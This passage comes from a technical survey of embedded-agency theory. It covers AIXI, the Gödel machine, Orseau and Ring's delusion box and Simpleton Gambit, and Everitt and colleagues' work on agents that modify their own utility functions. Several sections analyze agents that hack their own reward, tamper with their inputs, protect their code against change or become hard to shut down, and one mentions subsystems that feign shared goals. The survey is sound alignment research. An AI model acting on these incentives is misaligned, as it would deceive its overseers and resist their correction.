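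A commenter, jimrandomh, went further and argued that the self-modeling problem disappears once utility depends on the agent's model of the world, because the agent can then find itself in that model. That leaves the problem of defining the utility function, which two replies suggest is very hard. The agent has only its perceptions, so someone has to specify how its utility depends on the world behind them. The function would also have to assign sensible values to the internal states of arbitrary programs, most of which contain nothing that looks like a paperclip.

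An agent with goals about the world, such as protecting the Earth, also has to distinguish its own death from the end of the world. To an agent that maximizes reward, both outcomes are equally worthless. V_V gives the example of an AI that crashes its spaceship into an asteroid to deflect it from the Earth. The AI can see the point of this only if it can represent the Earth after its own destruction. Bensinger notes that a program that halts, and so stops printing, instead predicts the end of everything.

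### Seeing no point in self-improvement

An agent that does not connect its thinking with any object in the world has no reason to expect that improving any object will improve its thinking. This complaint applies to AIXI*tl* and other limited approximations, which could think better with better hardware, but not to AIXI itself, which has unlimited computing power by definition.

Xia suggests rewarding the agent for anything that looks like an upgrade. Bensinger replies that the agent would then learn which changes impress its trainers, which is a different problem from learning which changes make it more intelligent.

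The commenter dankane described how an agent might find out about its hardware unaided. AIXI discovers a large computer, called BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own. It makes a trivial change to BRAIN so that one unimportant output differs from its own, and confirms that the world responds to BRAIN's output. Bensinger accepted this scenario but thought AIXI would regard BRAIN only as a useful tool, and would experiment on it less carefully than people experiment on themselves. Dankane answered that AIXI would still expect to lose its influence over its percepts if it damaged BRAIN, and so would have reason enough to be careful.

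Hutter apparently takes a similar view. Cole Wyeth, who has worked with Hutter on embedded agents, reported in a comment on Bensinger's dialogue that Hutter does not expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. An agent with a camera sees its own hand as it writes, and can use such observations to model its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions.

That exception matters for self-improvement. AIXI can learn that BRAIN transmits its decisions, and it can learn to repair the cables and replace the arm. But its formula still assumes that its decisions will come from the same calculation whatever happens to BRAIN. It cannot compare the plans it would make after an upgrade with those it would make without one, so it cannot work out what the upgrade is worth. The replies do less to remove this symptom than the other two, at least for an agent with limited computing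 power.

### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats AIXI as one example of a wider problem. It contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he can think about the game without thinking about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than her world, is made of the same kind of parts as the rest of it, and can reason about and improve herself.

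Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as the model of Alexei, and call such agents dualistic. They object that AIXI defines rationality using an agent much larger than the world it has to learn about, not that nobody can run AIXI. They compare themselves to a theorist who uses an abstract model to understand something, while a programmer objects that the model would take too long to run. AIXI makes them feel that they really understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy in the same way.

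They divide the subject into four overlapping areas.

The problem in **decision theory** is to define what it means for Emmy to choose. AIXI compares actions by using each one as an input to its hypotheses, but Emmy's choice is already a fact about her world. If she is certain she will not take an action, the usual formula for its expected value divides zero by zero.

An agent that searches for proofs can choose the smaller of two rewards. Suppose it can take $5 or $10, and will take the $5 if it proves that this yields more than taking the $10 would. If it proved the statement "taking the $5 yields 5, and taking the $10 yields 0", it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, because in logic a conditional about an action that never happens counts as true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. With enough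 time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

**Embedded world-models** are models small enough to fit inside the agent. Emmy cannot store even one complete hypothesis about her world, so she cannot learn as AIXI does, by starting with a set of hypotheses that includes the true one and eliminating the others. She might know the laws of physics exactly and still be unable to work out most of their consequences. This area includes naturalized induction and the question of what an agent should do when it discovers that the things it values do not appear in its best theory of the world.

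**Robust delegation** concerns an agent that builds a more intelligent successor, or turns into one by learning. The first agent decides what the successor will be like, but cannot check all of the successor's reasoning. The successor has to serve goals that the first agent may be unable to write down fully. The Löbian obstacle limits how far an agent can trust a reasoner at least as powerful as itself.

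**Subsystem alignment** concerns conflicts inside one agent. An agent that wants to save the world may create a part whose only task is to make money, and that part may propose plans that would make money but ruin the world. Such a conflict can also arise by accident, because an agent that searches a rich enough space of programs may select one that pursues a goal of its own. That program has a reason to appear to share the agent's goal.

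## Where the Gödel machine separates itself from the world

In several respects, a Gödel machine comes much closer than AIXI to a naturalistic design because it has axioms about its own computer. But those axioms also separate the machine from everything else.

### What the machine can represent about itself

The Gödel machine meets the requirement in *Embedded Agency* that an agent's model fit inside the world it describes. Its axioms are a finite text in its own memory, and a short text can describe a large world. For example, the machine can prove something about a lamp without simulating the whole room the lamp is in.

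A Gödel machine's environment doesn't have to be computable. Schmidhuber points out that many physicists describe nature with real numbers, most of which no program can compute, but that every physics textbook is a finite string of symbols. A Gödel machine could reason from the same strings. AIXI, by contrast, gives no weight to an environment that no program can approximate.

The Gödel machine's utility function accounts for the resources that computation uses, and the environment keeps changing while the machine searches for proofs. But AIXI's environment doesn't change until AIXI acts, however long it takes to calculate the action.

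The Gödel machine's life can also end. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that needs at least a liter of gasoline per hour, has to find hidden fuel depots, and receives reward in proportion to its lifetime. It dies after 100 years at the latest, or earlier if its tank runs dry or it falls off a cliff. If the axioms include these rules, the robot can prove that a route is fatal before taking any risk, so it doesn't need the punishments or spare computers that might teach AIXI the same lesson. But the designers have to supply this knowledge. If the robot had to discover for itself that falling off a cliff is fatal, it would be no better off than AIXI, since it cannot learn from its own death.

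The Gödel machine's standard utility function gives death a value of zero, as AIXI's does, so a robot that expected only negative rewards would do best to drive off a cliff at once.

A Gödel machine's goals can concern the world itself. Utility is a function of both the machine's state *s* and the environment's state Env, so a designer could reward the robot for a lit lamp, and not just for an image of one. In the standard version, however, utility is a sum of rewards that arrive as inputs. To reward the robot for the lamp itself, a designer would have to write axioms that connect lamps to camera images, which in Bensinger's terms means writing the bridge hypothesis by hand.

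In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) objects that the Gödel machine does not model the possibility that its computer's resources may grow, or that the environment may damage the computer or its program. The first objection misses Schmidhuber's example of a machine that spends 10 of its 100 years building faster hardware. But the formalism has no obvious place for a faster processor inside the machine, because the rule *F* that computes each new state is fixed and performs one elementary operation per step. The simplest way to represent the new computer is as an object in the environment that receives problems through the output *y* and returns answers through the input *x*. The objection about damage is harder to answer.

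### Two kinds of state

*Cartesian agent*, an Arbital encyclopedia entry, describes a Cartesian model as one in which the agent and the environment are different types of thing, whereas the atoms inside a human being are of the same type as the atoms outside. The Gödel machine is Cartesian in this sense, because its own states are strings of bits from a set S, while the environment's states come from another set, E, which the designer has to specify for each problem. In Schmidhuber's diagram of the memory, the word "environment" is outside the box.

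The rule *F* is less strict than the diagram because it takes the environment's previous state as an argument and does not limit the environment's influence to the input *x*. A designer could choose an *F* under which a hot room flips bits anywhere in memory, or a falling anvil sets every bit to zero.

The restriction comes from the hardware axioms, which specify how the parts of *s* other than *x* change from one step to the next. Schmidhuber's examples describe computers in perfect working order. His axiom about the instruction pointer, for instance, applies at every step after the first until the machine's life ends at *T*, with no exception for faults. Under axioms like this, the robot can foresee a fall that destroys it, but not one that leaves it running with a damaged memory chip.

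The Gödel machine's model is Cartesian because *F* governs only the computer, while the environment follows laws of its own. In a naturalistic model, the same physics would govern the memory chip and the lamp. A fixed *F* would not by itself make the model Cartesian, since the laws of physics are presumably fixed too, and a naturalistic agent could assume so.

The designers supply the environment's laws too. In *The New AI*, another account of the design, the axioms formalize "known" probabilistic properties of the environment. If these axioms are weak, the machine can learn from its inputs which rules fit. But those rules govern only the inputs that arrive in *x*, so the machine does not learn from them that the room it runs in can also change the rest of its memory.

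### Parts that no rewrite can reach

A *switchprog* can rewrite all the software, but not the clock or the input *x*. A real robot could get around this limit by opening its own case and unplugging the clock. In the formalism, that would be an ordinary action sent through *y*, but its result would violate the axiom that the clock advances by one at every step.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) notes that the Gödel machine has an explicit opportunity to modify itself, through access to its source code, and that other kinds of self-modification are conceivable. The machine must prove the target theorem only before it uses that access, and the robot's arm provides another way to change the code. The problem solver, which can be almost any program at the start, moves the arm and otherwise acts on the environment without proving anything. If the arm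 knocks a memory board loose, the machine's code changes without a proof.

In the LessWrong discussion *AI reflection problem*, a commenter considered a simpler design, in which a fixed proof searcher improves a separate program that acts in the world. The commenter thought that all such models share a drawback with AIXI, because they treat programs as existing outside the universe, and warned that the acting program could accidentally destroy its own hardware or the proof searcher's. Another participant noticed that, oddly, the programs the Gödel machine would turn into through its self-improvement module are not the same as those it would let replace it by other means.

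There is also an argument for keeping some parts out of the program's reach. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe an idealized program that simulates and edits its own code. They prove that it makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine if it adopts Schmidhuber's proof requirement and search method. They also prove that a program of the general kind can rewrite every region of its source, including a safety rule and the code that enforces it. Therefore, only something outside the program, such as hardware or an institution, can guarantee that the rule survives.

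This is a good reason to put a safeguard where the program's instructions cannot change it. But in a robot, the safeguard would also have to be out of the arm's reach. Zhang and colleagues mostly set physical interference aside. Their proof that a self-modifying system needs a complete description of itself assumes that the system computes every change to its code, which excludes blind physical damage and edits by outsiders.

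### A bit flipped by heat

Schmidhuber does not work through a case in which the hardware violates its axioms. The following example is an inference from his definitions.

Suppose bit 500 belongs to the initial problem solver and starts as 0. According to the hardware axioms, a bit keeps its value unless an instruction writes to it. Only a *switchprog* can write to this part of memory, and none has run yet. At step 1,000,000, heat flips the bit to 1. A later proof technique, one of the programs that write proofs, then produces these lines:

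1. Bit 500 was 0 at step 1. (Initial-state axiom)
2. No instruction wrote to bit 500 before step 2,000,000. (From the code and the hardware axioms)
3. Bit 500 was 0 at step 2,000,000. (From lines 1 and 2 and the hardware axioms)
4. Bit 500 was 1 at step 2,000,000. (Observation by *state2theorem*)
5. Bit 500 was not 0 at step 2,000,000. (From line 4)
6. Bit 500 was 0 at step 2,000,000, or running the present *switchprog* at step 3,000,000 has higher utility than carrying on. (From line 3)
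7. Running the present *switchprog* at step 3,000,000 has higher utility than carrying on. (From lines 5 and 6)

*State2theorem* tests whether bits might change while it reads them, but here the bit changed long before the reading, so the instruction adds line 4. Schmidhuber accepts such observations without further proof on the grounds that the computation has already shown them to be true. Line 6 follows because "A or B" is true whenever A is true. Line 5 then rules out the first half of line 6, which leaves the second. In classical logic, this pattern lets an inconsistent system prove every statement, which logicians call the principle of explosion.

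Line 7 is a target theorem. *Check* accepts it and, if there is enough time, runs the *switchprog*. The proof is the same whether that program improves the robot, erases the problem solver or installs a new utility function. The same steps could also prove that switching is worse than carrying on, but *check* doesn't search for a proof of the opposite. Since the initial search favors short techniques, the first program to pass is likely to be one that is easy to write, whether or not it is good.

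The flip causes this only if a single technique derives both sides of the contradiction, because the machine erases the current proof before it tests the next technique. But the axioms behind lines 1 to 3 are always available, so the danger remains for as long as the bit stays flipped. Line 2 covers almost two million steps, but a general theorem about which instructions can write to which parts of memory would be enough to prove it.

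If no technique reads the bit, the machine may never derive a contradiction. Its proofs about the problem solver then describe a program it is no longer running, so it can prove a false target theorem through valid reasoning. Heat could also damage *check* itself, and the machine might then run a *switchprog* without proof.

Error-correcting memory makes such faults very rare, but the machine may run for a long time. Suppose it has 10^10 bits of memory, and each has a 10^−15 chance per hour of an uncorrected error. About nine such errors would be expected over 100 years. All software relies on its hardware, but while a flipped bit may cause a wrong result or a crash in an ordinary program, it can also lead a Gödel machine to accept an arbitrary rewrite of itself.

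The machine cannot be relied on to correct the faulty axiom either. According to the original axioms, bits never flip by themselves, so replacing the axiom would take time and bring no benefit. After a flip, the machine could prove that the replacement was worthwhile, but it could prove the same of every other rewrite.

### Hardware that makes mistakes

In a short passage on probabilistic hardware, Schmidhuber writes that all physical hardware is error-prone and that a realistic Gödel machine should take this into account. Its expected-value calculations would then cover the hardware as well as the environment, and every theorem would be true only with some probability.

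This removes the contradiction from the example. The hardware axiom might now give each bit that no instruction writes to a probability of at least 1 − 10^−15 per hour of keeping its value. Line 3 then states that bit 500 was almost certainly 0, and line 4 records an unlikely event. Schmidhuber himself notes that a prediction with a probability below 1 does not necessarily contradict an observation that fails to match it.

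The machine then needs a new rule for when to rewrite itself. Suppose a proof relies on 1,000 observations, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is about 10%. If the rewrite gains 100 points when the proof is right and loses 1,000 when it is wrong, its expected value is 0.9 · 100 − 0.1 · 1,000 = −10. The machine should reject the rewrite, even though the theorem is probably true. *Check* therefore cannot accept a target theorem just because it is likely enough to be true. It must compare expected utilities, taking into account the chance of errors in the proof and in *check* itself. Schmidhuber says the verification mechanism must allow for uncertainty, but he does not state the new target theorem or extend the Global Optimality Theorem to this case.

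His extension also treats errors as chance events inside the computer, whose next state depends randomly on its current state. That covers random faults, but it gives the robot no reason to move away from a heater unless an axiom links the error rate to the temperature of the room. Suppose a memory of 10^9 bits has an error rate of 10^−12 per bit per hour in a cool room and 10^−8 next to the heater. The robot should then expect one error every 1,000 hours in the cool room and ten per hour near the heater, and it could use this to prove that moving is worthwhile.

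*F* allows such an axiom because it takes the environment's state as an input. The Gödel machine can therefore represent outside damage that its designers have anticipated. But if the axioms rule out some other kind of damage, such as a technician replacing the processor with one that follows different rules, observing its effects can again produce a contradiction.

### Is the machine part of its environment?

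V_V suggested that a Gödel machine could perhaps represent itself as part of its environment, which conflicts with Yudkowsky's description of Schmidhuber and Hutter as builders of a "clean Cartesian AI". The machine's design supports V_V, because its axioms about itself and its environment belong to one formal system and a single proof can use both. A designer could also include the physical computer in Env, with its chips, cables and electric charges, and add a bridge axiom such as "bit 500 is 1 exactly when this capacitor is charged".

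The axioms would then conflict even if no accident happened. The physical description would imply that heat can drain the capacitor, while the original hardware axioms would imply that the bit cannot change unless an instruction writes to it. To remove the conflict, the designer would have to stop treating the hardware axioms as independent assumptions and derive them from the physics, as rules that usually hold at normal temperatures. The machine would then have the kind of self-description that a naturalistic design requires. Neither the proof search nor the target theorem prevents this, but it would take a lot of work. Steunebrink had not finished the hardware axioms by 2013, even though they did not include any physics.

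V_V therefore seems right about what the framework can express, and Yudkowsky seems right about the machine Schmidhuber specified. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, write that the usual framework for universal agents places the agent's computation outside the environment's. Schmidhuber's machine fits that description because *F* computes the agent and a separate rule computes everything else. Hibbard likewise describes the machine as a program that changes itself while running on hardware that cannot be altered.

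This separation is still easier to repair than AIXI's. None of AIXI's hypotheses include its own calculation, and fixing that would require a different formula. A Gödel machine already has a model of its software and of how its processor should behave. It lacks a model of the physics that can make the processor behave differently, which a designer can add by changing the axioms. Yudkowsky's view that Schmidhuber and Hutter were fairly close to a clean naturalistic design is therefore more plausible for the Gödel machine than for AIXI.

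Schmidhuber and Steunebrink also co-authored a paper on a system with much less of this separation. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) sets out the requirements for AERA, the architecture that grows from a small initial program. The system must model itself in its environment and cope with incomplete, uncertain and inconsistent knowledge. It can treat its sensors and motors as part of the environment, so that it can predict or recognize their failure. A motor has to report the command it carried out, because this may differ from the one it received.

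In return, Nivel and colleagues give up any claim that AERA is optimal. They say only that it does its best with limited knowledge and resources. A prototype learned to hold a spoken dialogue with people by observing others do it. Nivel and colleagues also prevent AERA from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, because a system that could change that part might escape the limits its designers had set.

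### AIXI, AIXI*tl* and the Gödel machine compared

The table describes the original versions of the three agents. For the Gödel machine, this means the standard version with error-free hardware.

| | AIXI | AIXI*tl* | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-model | None; no hypothesis can compute AIXI | Some environments contain a copy of it, but its candidate programs are too slow to simulate the copy | Axioms describe the hardware and all the initial software |
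| Boundary | Between the agent's calculation and the environment; only actions and percepts cross it | Same as AIXI | Between the computer's state and the environment's; only *x* and *y* cross it |
| Resource limits | None | Fixed limits on the length and running time of candidate programs; the reward ignores the time spent computing | Limited memory and lifetime; utility includes the cost of computing |
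| Mortality | Missing probability in the prior; surviving a danger lowers the estimated risk | Its candidates' value estimates use the same prior | Life ends at *T*, which actions can postpone or bring forward; the axioms allow for death but not for damage |
| Goals | Sum of rewards received as percepts | Same as AIXI | Any formalizable function of the machine's and the environment's states; normally the expected sum of reward inputs |
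| Modifiable parts | None | None; the agent chooses among fixed programs | All software, including the proof searcher, axioms and utility function, but not *F*, the clock or the input *x* |

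## Agents whose code the environment can change

Laurent Orseau of AgroParisTech and Mark Ring of IDSIA worked on the same gap, starting from AIXI. They kept Hutter's way of predicting and planning but moved the agent's program into the environment in stages. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011) let the environment read the program. Their later models let the environment write to it and finally run it.

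### An environment that can read the program

The 2011 paper is the first in the conference proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011). At every step, its agent chooses both an ordinary action and the program that will choose its next action. An outside computer with unlimited speed runs these programs, so thinking takes no time. The environment can respond to the program's text but cannot alter it.

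An ordinary environment responds only to actions, so two programs with the same policy always get the same reward. If the environment can also read code, the two programs can get different rewards. For any program, there is an environment that gives that program a reward of 0 at every step and any other program a reward of 1. Orseau and Ring conclude in their 2012 paper that no reinforcement-learning agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in all such environments.

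They compare four agents that plan much as AIXI does and differ only in what they value and when:

| Agent | Utility at each step | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the latest reward, from 0 to 1 | the next *m* steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations meet a goal, which can happen only once | all steps, each with half the weight of the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its observation correctly | the next *m* steps, equally |
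| Knowledge-seeking | minus the prior weight of all environments that still fit the history | only the step *m* steps ahead |

AIXI is the reinforcement-learning agent with a Solomonoff-style prior.

### The Simpleton Gambit

In Orseau and Ring's Simpleton Gambit, a famous scientist whom you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy, all-knowing or immortal, whichever you prefer, but also as intelligent as a stone. An environment that can read an artificial agent's code can make it the same kind of offer. The environment gives the maximum reward for as long as it finds a simpleton's program, which always takes the same action, in place of the original.

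Suppose the environment offers a reinforcement-learning agent a reward of 1 per step if it lets its code be changed to make it a simpleton. The agent looks 100 steps ahead and expects to earn 0.6 per step if it declines. It accepts, because that gives a total reward of 100 instead of 60. If the change might fail and leave it a simpleton with no reward, it still accepts when the chance of success is above 60%. The LessWrong wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit* states the general rule that a utility maximizer accepts a genuine offer of this kind. An agent that wrongly believes it has received such an offer ends up with very little reward, because it can no longer act.

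The other agents' answers follow from their utility functions. The goal-seeking agent accepts if the environment will then meet its goal sooner than the agent could by itself. The knowledge-seeking agent accepts if the environment will send it observations that rule out more hypotheses than it could rule out alone. Its utility depends only on the history, so it doesn't matter that nobody is left to understand the observations. The prediction-seeking agent has less reason to accept, because in a computable environment it makes only a limited number of errors anyway. An agent that values only the preservation of its original code always refuses.

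### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper from 2011, Ring and Orseau let the agent alter its own inputs. Their delusion box is any mechanism that changes observations before they reach the agent, such as a photograph a robot holds in front of its camera. Each action has two parts: a program for the box and an ordinary action for the world behind it. The box passes observations on unchanged until the agent reprograms it.

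The reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step. Let *P* be the agent's probability that the box exists, and *r* its average reward per step without using it. Using the box is worth more than *P* per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P* · *r* + (1 − *P*), which assumes that the agent would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box whenever *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), and may use it at lower values of *P*. If *r* is 0.5, a probability above two thirds is enough.

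The goal-seeking agent may need much less certainty to use the box. Suppose three false observations would meet its goal, while reaching the goal without the box takes ten actions. Each additional step halves the value, so using the box is worth at least *P* · 2^(−3) and working without it is worth 2^(−10). The agent uses the box if *P* is above 2^(−7), or about 0.8%.

The prediction-seeking agent makes the box print something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros. Learning that the world contains a box takes fewer errors than learning how the rest of the world works, so the agent starts doing this before it understands its surroundings.

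Ring and Orseau compare the box to a drug, but the reinforcement-learning agent replaces only its reward and can still reason and see everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the real environment.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting reason to use the box. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explains that this agent cannot learn anything from observations it has written itself, because it already knows what they will be. But the 2011 version worked only in deterministic environments, and could mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. Orseau says that a successor he was designing with Tor Lattimore and Hutter, for environments with randomness, did not have this defect.

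Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. This is reasonable if self-deception is the only concern, but the agent's utility function includes nothing its designers want except exploration, so it would value a destructive experiment as much as an equally informative harmless one.

They add in a footnote that a Gödel machine's design would not keep it from using the box.

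### When the environment can write to the program

In the second half of the paper, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns an observation and the program that will actually run. The agent may then go on acting under a program that no longer pursues its goal, which is a kind of death that AIXI's formula cannot represent.

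Ring and Orseau add a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step when its program is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. This agent may stop exploring. Suppose it thinks that one of its two actions will probably cause the environment to delete its program for a step and then restore it. After a certain point it never tries that action again, so it will not find out whether the danger has passed.

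An optimal reinforcement-learning agent can behave exactly like the survival agent. In Ring and Orseau's example, the agent has a delusion box, and the only program that can replace its own is a simpleton that sets the box to output 0. The agent keeps its reward at 1 for as long as its own program runs, so its utility is 1 at exactly the same steps as the survival agent's would be. Ring and Orseau prove this only for an agent that already knows its environment, but they expect a learning agent to come to behave similarly.

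The other agents face conflicts. A prediction-seeking agent needs information about the world to avoid threats, but new information causes prediction errors. A goal-seeking agent may first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, because it needs intelligence to keep learning, but it gets no utility from survival alone.

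Orseau does not think every danger requires this framework. He told MIRI that a traditional agent can foresee that an anvil will end its rewards, as commenters also argued when they defended AIXI against Bensinger. But he limits this defense to an agent whose brain never breaks or ages and is immune to heat, drugs and magnetic fields. Otherwise, the agent may not compute its actions the way it assumed it would.

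Memory needs the same protection as code. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring show that when the environment can modify an agent's memory, there are some environments where only truly random behavior is optimal. Suppose a robot has to go straight at one junction and turn at the next, but the junctions look the same and the environment erases its memory in between. A deterministic policy makes the same choice both times and always fails, while a robot that flips a coin at each junction succeeds a quarter of the time. AIXI is deterministic, and because its formula assumes a perfect memory, it would never calculate any benefit from flipping the coin.

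### Shared memory, then shared computation

All these agents still run on a computer outside the world. Orseau and Ring removed this outside computer in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). They began with bounded optimality, Stuart Russell's idea that the best agent is the best program for a given machine, and combined it with Legg's measure of performance across many environments. In this starting model, each program has a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of computing steps per interaction. If the program runs out of time, a default action replaces its answer. The program may also choose its successor within the same limits.

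The next step, which they call space embedding, moves the program and its memory into the environment and temporarily drops the limits. Let πₜ be the contents of the agent's memory at step *t*, including its program, and let *h* be the record of earlier steps. The program proposes new contents π′, and the environment determines the actual contents πₜ₊₁:

V(πₜ, h) = Σ_π′ πₜ(π′) · Σ_πₜ₊₁ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h, πₜ, π′) · [ γₜ · u(h, πₜ, π′, πₜ₊₁) + V(πₜ₊₁, h πₜ π′) ]

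Here πₜ(π′) is the probability that the program proposes π′, and ρ is a model of the environment, which may be a mixture of many hypotheses. The utility function is *u*, and γₜ is the weight of step *t*. The formula needs no separate channel for observations, because the environment can write a camera image or any other data directly into the agent's memory. The agent can also predict that people will give it new sensors or better code.

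According to Orseau and Ring, AIXI, AIXI*tl* and the Gödel machine cannot, even in principle, predict changes that the environment makes to their source code. This is correct for Hutter's agents but too strong for the Gödel machine, whose rule *F* allows for such changes.

The space-embedded agent still has an outside computer that works out its proposals instantly. Space-time embedding gives that work to the environment as well, so a single rule produces the proposal and everything that happens to it. The two sums merge into one, and the definition becomes:

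π* = argmax V(π₁), over all initial programs π₁ of at most *l* bits

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ_πₜ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ) ]

In words, the best agent is the string of at most *l* bits that leads to the highest expected utility if someone puts it into the world and lets the world run. The limit *l* is the amount of code the programmers are prepared to write, and without it the best string might be infinitely long. The limit applies only at the start, and the program may grow later if the environment has room. The formula no longer needs a time limit, since the environment determines how fast the program runs.

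Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed local rules. The initial program is the starting pattern of a square of cells. Utility is 1 while a critical part of the pattern, the agent's "heart", remains intact. Moving patterns from outside the square can destroy the heart, so a good program has to avoid them.

Suppose the designers have two candidates. Program A does nothing, and its heart has a 90% chance of surviving each step. Program B builds a barrier during the first step, which has a 30% chance of destroying the heart but makes it safe afterward if it survives. If three steps count equally, A is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 2.4, and B is worth 2.1. If ten steps count, A is worth about 5.9 and B is worth 7. The formula selects B for the longer period even if B contains no description of a heart and no calculation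 of risk, because the utility function is used to define the best program and need not appear in the program itself.

### What becomes of "agent" and "action"

AIXI's formula contains a maximum for every future action. The final formula of 2012 contains only one, over the initial program. The rest is a sum over what the environment may do, because the environment computes the program's later decisions. Orseau and Ring write that only the process that selects the initial program, such as a team of programmers, makes a genuine choice, and that the programmers are part of the environment too.

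The word "agent" also becomes vague. At the start, it refers to a definite string of bits. After the first few steps, the heart may have moved out of its original cells and the program may have spread into others. The symbol πₜ then stands only for the part of the world that the utility function evaluates, which can be the whole world, as when utility counts all the cells that are on. Orseau and Ring therefore leave open what makes something the same agent over time and what would count as its death.

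An embedded agent that tries to predict the results of its own calculations seems to face an endless regress, because predicting is also a calculation. The framework avoids this by evaluating each program from outside and selecting the best. The chosen program may reason about itself, but only as far as doing so improves its performance in its environment.

Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they object that it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence, since the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape.

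Orseau had already told MIRI, in answer to people who found the framework too general, that the traditional framework is hardly stricter, because it also counts a stone as an agent that ignores its inputs and always outputs the same value. He also thought that reality is this messy, since an AI might copy itself and spread across many machines. He replied "don't blame the framework, blame the real world" to those who found the framework too hard to use.

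His answer defends the definition as a description of the designers' problem, but it does not address Wyeth and Hutter's point about theory. AIXI's formula specifies how an agent should learn and plan, and Hutter could derive results from it. The 2012 formula contains no learning or planning, so almost everything about the best program depends on ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that we have very little insight into the universe ρ has to describe. The formula also evaluates programs from outside the world. It removes the Cartesian boundary from the specification but does not explain how a program inside the world could represent itself, its reasoning and its goals. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a similar model for agents that approve changes to themselves only after finding a proof.

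### Three ways to value the future

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because its future versions are more likely to achieve a goal if they still have it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, a 2016 paper by Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Hutter, examines when this argument holds.

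In one of the paper's two models, every action includes the name of the policy that will choose the next action. It includes a name rather than the policy itself because there are always more policies than actions. For the same reason, some policies have no name. In the other model, an action includes the agent's next utility function, and the next policy is the best one according to that function. The agent can make any such change at any step and knows what the change will do.

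The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it values the future:

| Agent | Value of an action | Utility function that counts | Who acts later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[ uₜ₊₁ + γ · V(π) ] | the one in place after each change | the present plan |
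| Ignorant | E[ uₜ + γ · V(π) ] | the present one | the present plan |
| Realistic | E[ uₜ + γ · V(πₜ₊₁) ] | the present one | the policy that the change puts in charge |

The factor γ discounts later steps, and π is the plan under evaluation.

These formulas give different answers even over two steps. Suppose a robot lives for two steps and doesn't discount future utility. Its original utility function assigns 0.8 to each press of a lever and 0 to waiting, and it plans to press twice. At the first step, it can also install a utility function that always returns 1. With this new function, the robot has no reason to prefer pressing, and in this example it waits.

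| Agent | Keep the old function | Install the new one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | install |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | either |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | keep |

By the original function, installing the new one really yields 0.8, so only the realistic robot evaluates both options correctly.

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent. For a hedonistic agent, a policy that always installs the utility function returning 1 is optimal, because no history can have a higher value. The agent might then care only about surviving to enjoy that utility, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone shuts it down.

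The theorem about ignorant agents states that two plans have the same value if they take the same actions in the world and differ only in how they change the agent. An ignorant agent therefore has no reason to avoid a harmful change. The change can be accidental. In the paper, a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer counts as modifying itself. According to Everitt and colleagues, agents that view the world dualistically are typically ignorant in this sense. AIXI fits the description, so the theorem makes one of Bensinger's complaints precise without depending on which programs are shortest.

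A realistic agent whose initial policy is optimal makes only harmless changes: at every later step, its current policy performs as well under the original utility function as the original policy would have. The proof goes step by step. Suppose the current policy is optimal and the agent considers a successor that would choose a worse action after some possible percept. The agent assigns every percept a positive probability, so installing this successor has a lower expected value than keeping the original policy, and an optimal agent does not install it.

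Bill Hibbard had already proved that some optimal policy never modifies itself. That result also applies to ignorant agents, which may choose a different, harmful policy that looks equally good to them. The 2016 theorem is more useful for safety because it covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent. But it covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to, and a new policy may act badly in others.

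The theorem protects the agent's utility function but not the function's inputs. The realistic chess player will not replace its utility function with "always return 1", but it could still alter the chess program to report a win. A realistic agent whose utility is its latest reward can keep this utility function forever and still spend its life using a delusion box.

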